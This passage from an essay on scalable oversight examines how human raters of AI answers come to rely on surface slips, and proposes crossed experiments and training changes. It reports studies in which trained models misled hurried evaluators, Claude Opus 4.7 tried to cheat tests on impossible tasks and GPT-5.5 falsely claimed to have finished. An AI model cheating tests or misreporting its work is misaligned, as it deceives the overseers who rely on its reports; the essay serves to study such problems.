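The original researchers replied that they had included the flaws on purpose, to imitate flawed human supervision. People with little time can't check a long article, so the researchers withheld it from the reward model too. They added that they had never told the model to deceive anyone, given it examples of deception or explicitly rewarded it for deceiving. They also said that developers who can't afford the computing power for long texts commonly shorten them. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper doesn't mention that the stories were shortened or that the reward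 model had no access to them.

The reply gives a stronger reason to hide the story from the reward model than to cut it for the language model. A hurried rater may well judge an answer without reading the source, but developers normally want the model to have read it. A model that can't work out the answer can gain little except by sounding convincing. The reading figures show that such a model can badly mislead people, but they probably overstate the effect of ordinary training.

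### What the critique leaves standing

The critique applies less to the programming result because the reward came from running tests, not from a reward model that lacked the story. But the code also cut about a third of the puzzle descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens. The limit may have encouraged dense, hard-to-read programs. The critics did not rerun this experiment with the faults fixed, but they would be somewhat surprised if the faults explained most of the effect.

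The researchers had also chosen to reward the model for passing easy tests, which checked only what hurried evaluators tend to check, so it is not very surprising that it wrote wrong programs that pass them. But the students who judged the programs were real people with limited time, and their acceptance rate for wrong programs was 18 percentage points higher. This supports the selection effect, though an experiment with ten students and a small model can't show how large the effect is in current products.

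The students learned their habits from their own experience with programs, not from a course for raters. Someone who learned the same habits from feedback on checkable items would presumably have been misled in the same way.

### The mistakes that reviewers miss

*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, by researchers at UK AISI, applies a similar argument to AI agents that do safety research. Some research tasks, such as deciding how much a test of one model reveals about another, have no clear standard of success, and people judge them badly in systematic ways. If developers train agents on human approval of such work, only the mistakes that reviewers notice lower the reward. Training therefore removes those mistakes first, and the ones that remain are increasingly those that reviewers miss.

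Human researchers also revise their work until reviewers approve of it. The paper argues that AI research is under more of this pressure, and that agents will make mistakes unlike those people make. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and so reveal to the model being examined that it is being tested for secretly pursuing its own goals. A reviewer who learned to spot errors in people's work might not think to check the file names. Agents can also produce so much work that reviewers have less time for each piece.

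Reviewers can miss a larger share of a model's mistakes even as the model makes far fewer than before. Whether people end up accepting more wrong work depends on which change is greater.

The paper acknowledges that many current errors are still relatively easy to catch, so selection has not gone very far yet. When developers gave models impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29% of samples. But the paper predicts that errors will become harder to catch as agents take on harder tasks. Its possible remedies include choosing and training judges, but it considers these probably insufficient because human judgement has limits that training cannot remove.

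### False citations in current models

Training hasn't eliminated false citations, even though a rater can often check whether a source exists in less than a minute. The rate of false citations varies greatly between models.

Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten models, most of them small, for academic references without letting them search the web, then looked the references up in three databases. The rate of false references ranged from 11.4% for GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Claude Haiku 4.5. GPT-5-mini did better than the older GPT-4o-mini (45.3%), but Haiku 4.5 did worse than the older Haiku 3.5 (48.8%). The true rates may be somewhat lower, because a later check found that 8 of 75 references classed as false were real. *GhostCite* (2026) found a wider range among 13 models, from 14% to 95%.

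Some surface signs of a false reference carry over between models. Naser trained a simple program to recognise false references from their text alone, and it achieved an AUC of 0.88. On references from models left out of its training, the AUC was still 0.83. A rater might learn similar signs, but they would only help her judge the reference, not the argument it supports.

A model can also avoid false references by giving none. When Naser asked the models about the same topics without requesting references, none of their 3,030 answers contained a formal citation. A rater who relied on false citations to recognise wrong answers would have had no way to identify them here.

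Models that can search the web also cite pages that don't exist. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the links in answers from ten such systems. Between 3% and 13% of the links were dead and had no copy in the Wayback Machine, a large archive of web pages, so the pages had probably never existed. The highest rate came from a version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro that writes long research reports. Its reports averaged 113 links, about 15 of them to such pages. If these links are spread fairly evenly, almost every report contains at least one, whether its conclusions are right or wrong. A rater who finds one therefore learns little about whether the report is right, though counting them might help if wrong reports contain more.

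Rao and colleagues also gave three models a tool for checking links and let them correct their answers. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Working links help readers, but the tool checks only whether a page exists, not whether it supports the claim. It could therefore remove nearly all the dead links from an answer without correcting any false claims.

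*HalluHard* (2026) counts a claim as a hallucination if the cited source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. In 950 conversations about law, research, medicine and programming, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-thinking had hallucination rates of about 30% even with web search. The models still had difficulty making sure that their sources supported their claims. To catch these errors, a rater has to read the source rather than only check that it exists.

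Models that write programs make a similar mistake when they tell users to install software packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) found that five models invented between 3.6% and 5.0% of the package names they gave. All five did better than the average commercial model in an earlier study (5.2%), but none beat the best model of 2024, GPT-4 Turbo (3.59%). The error has persisted for years even though anyone can detect it by looking up the package name.

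Comparable figures for arithmetic slips are hard to find. Maths tests are usually marked on the final result, so they don't show how often a reader would notice a wrong sum in an ordinary answer, such as one about a merger.

These studies measure how often models make a particular error, but not how well that error predicts a wrong answer (its cue validity). A trainer would have to measure cue validity separately for each new model, especially one trained on the verdicts of raters who looked for false citations.

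## How to test what raters have learned, and how to train them differently

A trainer who measures a cue's validity learns how well it predicts errors in one model's answers, but not whether raters rely on it. An ordinary exam can't show this either, because surface slips and errors tend to occur together in it. The trainer needs a test in which slips no longer accompany errors.

### Crossing truth with tidiness

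The experimenter needs questions that experts can settle but raters can't in the time allowed. A problem in organic chemistry or contract law might suit a rater who has studied neither. For each question, the experimenter prepares four answers: right and tidy, right and untidy, wrong and tidy, and wrong and untidy. An untidy answer contains a few slips that don't affect its conclusion, such as a misspelt name, a false page number or an arithmetic error in an aside. A wrong answer has a deeper fault, such as applying a legal rule to a case it doesn't cover. Each rater sees only one of the four answers to any question, and sees equal numbers of each kind overall.

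Suppose that raters who have practised on checkable items produce these results.

| | Tidy | Untidy |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers rejected | 15% | 65% |
| Wrong answers rejected | 20% | 70% |

Slips raise the rejection rate by 50 percentage points for right and wrong answers alike, while a wrong conclusion raises it by only 5. The raters are 52.5% accurate, barely better than guessing. But with the same four rejection rates, they would be 71% accurate on answers like those in the invented practice set, where 80% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones contained slips.

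The sceptic and the discriminating rater from the worked example would produce different patterns, assuming that slips influence neither of them.

| Rater | Effect of slips | Effect of a wrong conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Raters who look for slips | 50 points | 5 points |
| Blanket sceptic, who rejects 60% of all answers | 0 | 0 |
| Discriminating rater, who rejects 60% of wrong answers and 30% of right ones | 0 | 30 points |

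Percentage-point differences shrink when a rater rejects nearly everything or nearly nothing, so the experimenter should also calculate d′ separately for tidy and untidy answers. For the raters who look for slips, d′ is about 0.2 for tidy answers and 0.1 for untidy ones.

Besides slips, an experimenter could vary an answer's length, formality or number of citations in the same way. Oliveira and colleagues found that people evaluating AI answers relied heavily on these cues, though their participants were few and specialised.

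### Comparison groups and numbers

The trained raters may have distrusted untidy answers before they took the course, so an untrained group has to take the same test. Another group should receive bogus training of the same length, to separate the effect of the course's content from the effect of taking any course. The experimenter should assign people to the three groups at random.

The most informative answers are the wrong and tidy ones, because looking for slips doesn't help with them. Suppose untrained raters reject 20% of these and the experimenter wants to detect a rise to 30%. The number of independent judgements needed in each group is

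n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [0.2 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.7] / (0.3 − 0.2)²

which is about 290. The figure 1.96 limits the risk of a false positive to 5% in a two-sided test, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the rise if it is real.

Judgements by the same person are not independent, since some raters reject more answers than others. If each rater judges m answers of this kind and the correlation between her judgements is ρ, the experimenter has to multiply the total by 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 20 answers each and a correlation of 0.05, the total is about 570 judgements, or 29 raters per group. Each rater would judge 80 answers across all four kinds, which at ten minutes an answer takes nearly 390 hours per group. Judgements of the same question are also correlated, so the experimenter needs many questions as well as many raters.

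Raters who reject more of the wrong but tidy answers may just be more suspicious of all answers. To rule this out, the experimenter has to show that rejections of right and tidy answers rose by less. If the rejection rate stays at 15% for right and tidy answers but rises from 20% to 30% for wrong and tidy ones, detecting the difference between these changes takes about 490 independent judgements of each kind of answer in each group.

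### Earlier tests of style and substance

In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji (2023) ran part of this test on untrained people. They had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer to each of 40 general questions, varying the length and adding either factual or language errors. They then had judges compare the versions in pairs and converted the results into Elo ratings, a chess scale on which a higher number means more wins.

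| Version of the answer | Crowd workers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 100 words, grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| Several major factual errors, about 100 words | 1025 | 892 |

The major errors were obvious. One answer recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress. Even so, the crowd workers' ratings imply that they would prefer the correct long answer to the one with major errors only about 59% of the time, and would prefer the one with major errors to the correct short answer 58% of the time. The experts, who all had at least a master's degree, penalised factual errors much more heavily, though they judged only 200 of the 5,280 comparisons.

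The design crossed truth with length but not with grammar, because no version had both factual and grammatical errors. The questions were also easy enough for the public to judge. Still, people evidently bring strong preferences about presentation to the task, so the crossed test needs an untrained group.

Researchers already test reward models on combinations of correctness and style. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) explains that the benchmark RM-Bench includes each right and wrong answer in a plain style, a longer style, and a longer style with formatting, and pairs every right version with every wrong one. *RM-Bench* (2024) reports that even the best of nearly 40 reward models struggled to beat chance on the hard pairs, where the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. Newer reward models may do better. A developer could use the same method with slips instead of formatting to find out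 whether a reward model has learned its raters' habits.

### Knowing the answer, or trusting the model

A rater can also do well on a test by answering what she knows and deferring to the model on the rest, a strategy that Recchia and colleagues suspected in the experiment they reanalysed. If the model is right on 75% of the questions and she knows the answers to 20% of them, she scores 20% + 0.8 × 75%, or 80%, which is better than the model alone. A training course that taught facts that came up in the test could likewise make raters' judgement seem better without improving it.

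In their own experiments, Recchia and colleagues chose questions that few participants could answer unaided. In the first, they gave 192 people four two-choice questions each and let them question GPT-3.5. When asked directly, the model had answered three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants were right about 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, significantly below the model's 75%.

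Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. They scored 73%, compared with 69% for the others, and the gain from talking to the model did not differ significantly between the groups. In an exploratory analysis, reading both arguments made people more accurate when the model was wrong. However, their final probabilities were less accurate on average.

Some people did more than defer to the model. The researchers read 72 conversations in which people reached the right answer although the model's original answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. But in 40, people got the model to contradict itself, worked out the answer from what it told them, or both.

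The main experiment gave people more time. Each of its 106 freelancers judged GPT-4's answers to 48 questions, researching each one online for about 20 minutes. The answers were again right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answers. This group was 73% accurate and the other 74%, so neither beat the 75% they would have scored by always agreeing with the model. When GPT-4's answer was wrong, experts thought only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth.

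When they found no evidence against the model's answer, many participants took that as support for it. One participant who couldn't resolve a legal question wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Recchia and colleagues recommend comparing any method of oversight with simple deference. In the crossed test, half the answers are wrong, so a rater who accepts everything scores only 50%. To control for raters' prior knowledge, the experimenter can have similar people attempt the questions without seeing any answers, then drop the questions they get right more often than chance. Asking the raters beforehand would be more precise, but it might change how they judge. Jain and colleagues cite research in which people relied less on an AI system's advice if they had to make their own decision before seeing it.

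### A supply of marked errors

The crossed test needs wrong answers that look right and experts who agree on what is wrong with them. *FindTheFlaws* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) contains five collections of questions with sound and flawed solutions, covering medicine, mathematics, science, programming, law and Lojban. Experts checked the solutions and, in most of the collections, described or located the errors.

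The science collection suits the test best. It has 191 reliable questions in biology, chemistry and physics, each with a correct solution and a deceptive one. GPT-4 drafted the deceptive solutions, and experts, most with doctorates, revised most of the drafts, aiming to mislead a non-expert who had a calculator and time to search the web. An experimenter would only need to add slips to copies of both solutions to get all four kinds of answer.

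Because experts have marked the errors, the experimenter can also check why a rater rejected an answer. Someone who rejects a flawed solution because of a misspelt name is right for the wrong reason. In the medical collection, one clinician judged 58% of GPT-4's answers correctly but identified the same fault as the reference expert in only 34% of the flawed ones. An AI model compared the descriptions of the faults, so differences in wording may explain some of the mismatches.

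Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that errors introduced on purpose may differ from those of a deceptive model. Errors that survive training on raters' approval might differ from both. A developer can get more realistic errors by having experts mark wrong answers from the model whose answers the raters will judge.

Employers could also plant errors to check raters during ordinary work. In *EduPanel* (2026), 12 experts reviewed an AI system's scores for teaching videos. The researchers had changed 26 of the scores by at least two points and made them look like the rest. The experts knew that the system could be wrong, but not that anyone had planted errors. A manager could similarly add a few crossed items to each week's queue to check whether raters were starting to rely on slips.

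### Changing the practice set

A trainer can build the crossed design into the course. If the 200 practice answers include 50 of each kind, slips are equally common in right and wrong answers, and a rater who judges by them is correct only half the time. To pass, she has to find another way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Cue competition is also less of a problem, because slips no longer predict the feedback and so can't keep her from learning to look for weak arguments.

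This remedy follows from how raters learn the slip rule, but nobody appears to have tested it on raters of AI answers. The closest evidence is the experiment with Czech readers, in which feedback made readers rely less on readability, a misleading cue, but didn't stop them from using it. Raters might also learn a new shortcut. If one writer produces all the wrong but tidy answers, raters could start treating her turns of phrase as signs of error.

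The proportion of wrong answers in the practice set may also teach raters something. Le, Edmonds and colleagues (2010), in *Ensuring quality in crowdsourced search relevance evaluation*, recruited 255 crowd workers to label search results from an online shop. A phone case, for example, did not match a search for "iphone". Workers had to pass a practice stage and then saw more practice items as they worked. Feedback explained the correct answer when they made a mistake. In the test, 82.7% of the results were "not matching", but the researchers varied this share in the practice sets.

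In the table, the last column is an estimate from the published precision and recall of the majority votes.

| "Not matching" in practice | Accuracy of individual workers | "Not matching" results the majority recognised | Other results the majority labelled "not matching" (estimated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 69.0% | 86.5% | 35% |
| 23% | 70.8% | 91.7% | 32% |
| 47% | 74.9% | 91.9% | 30% |
| 56% | 76.3% | 86.3% | 30% |
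| 84% | 79.0% | 92.1% | 42% |

Individual workers were most accurate when the practice set resembled the test, but labelling everything "not matching" would have scored 82.7%, more than the average worker in any group. Majority votes were most accurate, at 87.7%, when about half the practice results were "not matching". When 84% of the practice results were "not matching", the majority recognised no more of the "not matching" results in the test and mislabelled more of the others. Le and colleagues conclude that workers notice a skew in the practice answers and come to expect it.

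Only 17 to 37 workers in each group passed the practice stage, and the paper reports no significance tests, so chance may explain some of these differences. The experiment also varied how often each label was correct, not which cues accompanied it. But it does suggest that balanced practice may lead raters to reject too many answers. Raters who have seen 100 wrong answers in 200 may expect the same proportion in their real work, where perhaps one in ten is wrong. Trainers should tell them the real proportion if they know it.

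### Holding back one kind of error

A course can also include more kinds of error, such as misread questions, causal conclusions drawn only from correlation, sources that don't support the claim, and forecasts that rest on an unstated assumption. No single cue catches all of these, so testing the support for an answer becomes a better use of a rater's time than memorising a list of cues.

The trainer should leave one kind of error out of the practice and include it in the final test. If trained raters catch more of these unfamiliar errors than untrained raters do, without rejecting more right answers, they have learned something that transfers. The kind left out should vary between raters, in case one is easier to spot. This test can't replace the crossed test, because it would show transfer between kinds of error, not from checkable to open-ended items. But a trainer can run it cheaply with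 only checkable answers, and raters who fail it are unlikely to do better on harder material.

The case for variety rests mostly on this reasoning. The meta-analysis of lie-detection courses recommended practice on varied accounts but did not show that it worked.

### Marking reasons as well as verdicts

A rater who rejects a wrong answer because of an arithmetic error normally hears only that she was right. If the trainer also grades her reason, she learns that the error was harmless and that the answer was wrong because, for example, it relied on a misreading of a medical trial.

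Frame-of-reference training, which explains why each mark is correct, has one of the better records among courses for managers and observers. But explanations don't always help. Players of the game *Bad News* who had to name the misleading technique improved less than those who were told only whether they were right.

Marking reasons also takes much more expert time, and experts may disagree about the reason even when they agree on the verdict. The clinicians in *FindTheFlaws* reported a median of 29 minutes per question. In its programming collection, experts judged arguments about whether a program worked. They identified the same fault as the reference expert 60% of the time when the argument reached the wrong conclusion, but only 26% of the time when it reached the right conclusion by faulty reasoning. So a trainer with a single answer key would sometimes mark a good reason as a mistake.

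An easier change is to have raters score accuracy separately from presentation, though this doesn't help raters who haven't checked the facts. When Wu and Aji asked for separate scores for accuracy, helpfulness and language, GPT-4's judgements of accuracy improved significantly, but the crowd workers' did not.

### Critiques written by AI

A developer can have another model point out deeper faults instead of teaching raters to find them. Recchia and colleagues describe an early experiment in which a model's critiques helped people find about 50% more flaws in summaries. The tasks were fairly simple, though, and raters still have to recognise when a critique is mistaken.

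Jain and colleagues compared nine forms of help from an AI fact-checker with no help. They focused on 280 sentences on which the fact-checker had low confidence and was less accurate than people. Unaided raters judged about 69% of these correctly. Only one form of help significantly improved accuracy, raising it to 73.3%. In that version, raters saw the search results and quotations the fact-checker had found, but not its reasoning or verdict.

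Raters who saw the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict as well as its search results and quotations were 84% to 86% accurate when it was right, but significantly less accurate than unaided raters when it was wrong. Raters who saw only the search results and quotations were 79.3% accurate when the fact-checker was right, compared with 71.3% for unaided raters. When it was wrong, they were 64.0% accurate, compared with 61.5%, so this help did no measurable harm. Like lateral reading, it gives raters outside evidence and leaves the judgement to them.

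In the later wave, when unaided raters had become more accurate, the quotations no longer made a significant difference. The fullest version, with reasoning, verdicts and a confidence score, made raters less accurate than if they had worked alone.

A rater who rejects whatever a critic criticises has replaced one sign of error with another, and how reliable the new sign is depends on the critic. The crossed test can also detect this if the experimenter attaches persuasive but mistaken critiques to some of the right answers.

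### Whether raters should ignore slips

Balanced practice may seem wasteful. If slips do accompany errors in a model's answers, a rater who has learned to disregard them loses evidence that takes seconds to collect.

How much she loses depends on whether she also tests the argument. The discriminating rater is right 65% of the time without using slips. Suppose slips appear in 30% of wrong answers and 10% of right ones, independently of what her test of the argument finds. If she also rejects every answer with a slip, she rejects 72% of the wrong answers and 37% of the right ones, and her accuracy rises to 67.5%. If slips appear in 10% of both, doing so lowers her accuracy to 63.5%. So as long as she also tests the argument, rejecting answers with slips changes her accuracy only slightly in either case.

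A trainer can therefore use balanced practice to teach raters to examine arguments, then tell them how often slips accompany errors in the current model's answers. Better still, raters can record slips separately and let the developer decide how much weight to give them. The developer can then change that weight when the model changes, without retraining the raters.

### Questions that even experts can't settle

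A harder objection to answer is that questions experts can settle differ from those nobody can settle. Researchers choose questions on which experts agree, and experts probably agree most readily when an answer contains a definite, identifiable mistake. In *Scalable Oversight*, Bridgers (2024) explained that her team at Google DeepMind studied fact-checking partly because its ground truth is "arguably more objective" than that of judgements about quality. Choosing tasks for this reason also leads researchers away from the judgements that raters find hardest.

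This selection can remove a large share of the material. *FindTheFlaws* excluded from its results 97 of the 319 questions in its medical collection because neither of the two clinicians who examined each one reached the official answer. It also left out the 18% of sentences in the legal, surgical and Lojban arguments on which reviewers disagreed. *EduPanel* also dropped planted errors on which expert consensus was unclear.

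On some tasks, little would remain after such a selection. In *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026), experts rated two kinds of AI-written plans for lung cancer research. A standard measure of their agreement was negative, and their scores for the same plan differed, on average, by more than the gap between the two kinds. Better instructions and training might have reduced the disagreement, but the plans may also have been too ambiguous or too similar in quality for experts to rank.

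The objection weakens a good result more than a bad one. If raters judge by slips even when an answer contains a mistake that an expert could point to, there is little reason to expect them to do better when the fault is harder to pin down. Raters who pass the test may still misjudge a long argument about vaccine policy. An experimenter can partly address this by including questions that took experts longer to settle and checking whether raters' d′ falls as the questions get harder.

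Part of the crossed test also works without an answer key. An experimenter could take a single answer about whether a merger will pay off, add a misspelt name and a wrong date to half the copies, and assign them to raters at random. If raters reject the copies with added errors at a rate 50 percentage points higher, they are relying on slips, whether or not the merger would pay off. A small difference would be harder to interpret, because the raters might be weighing the argument or relying on some other cue that both versions share.
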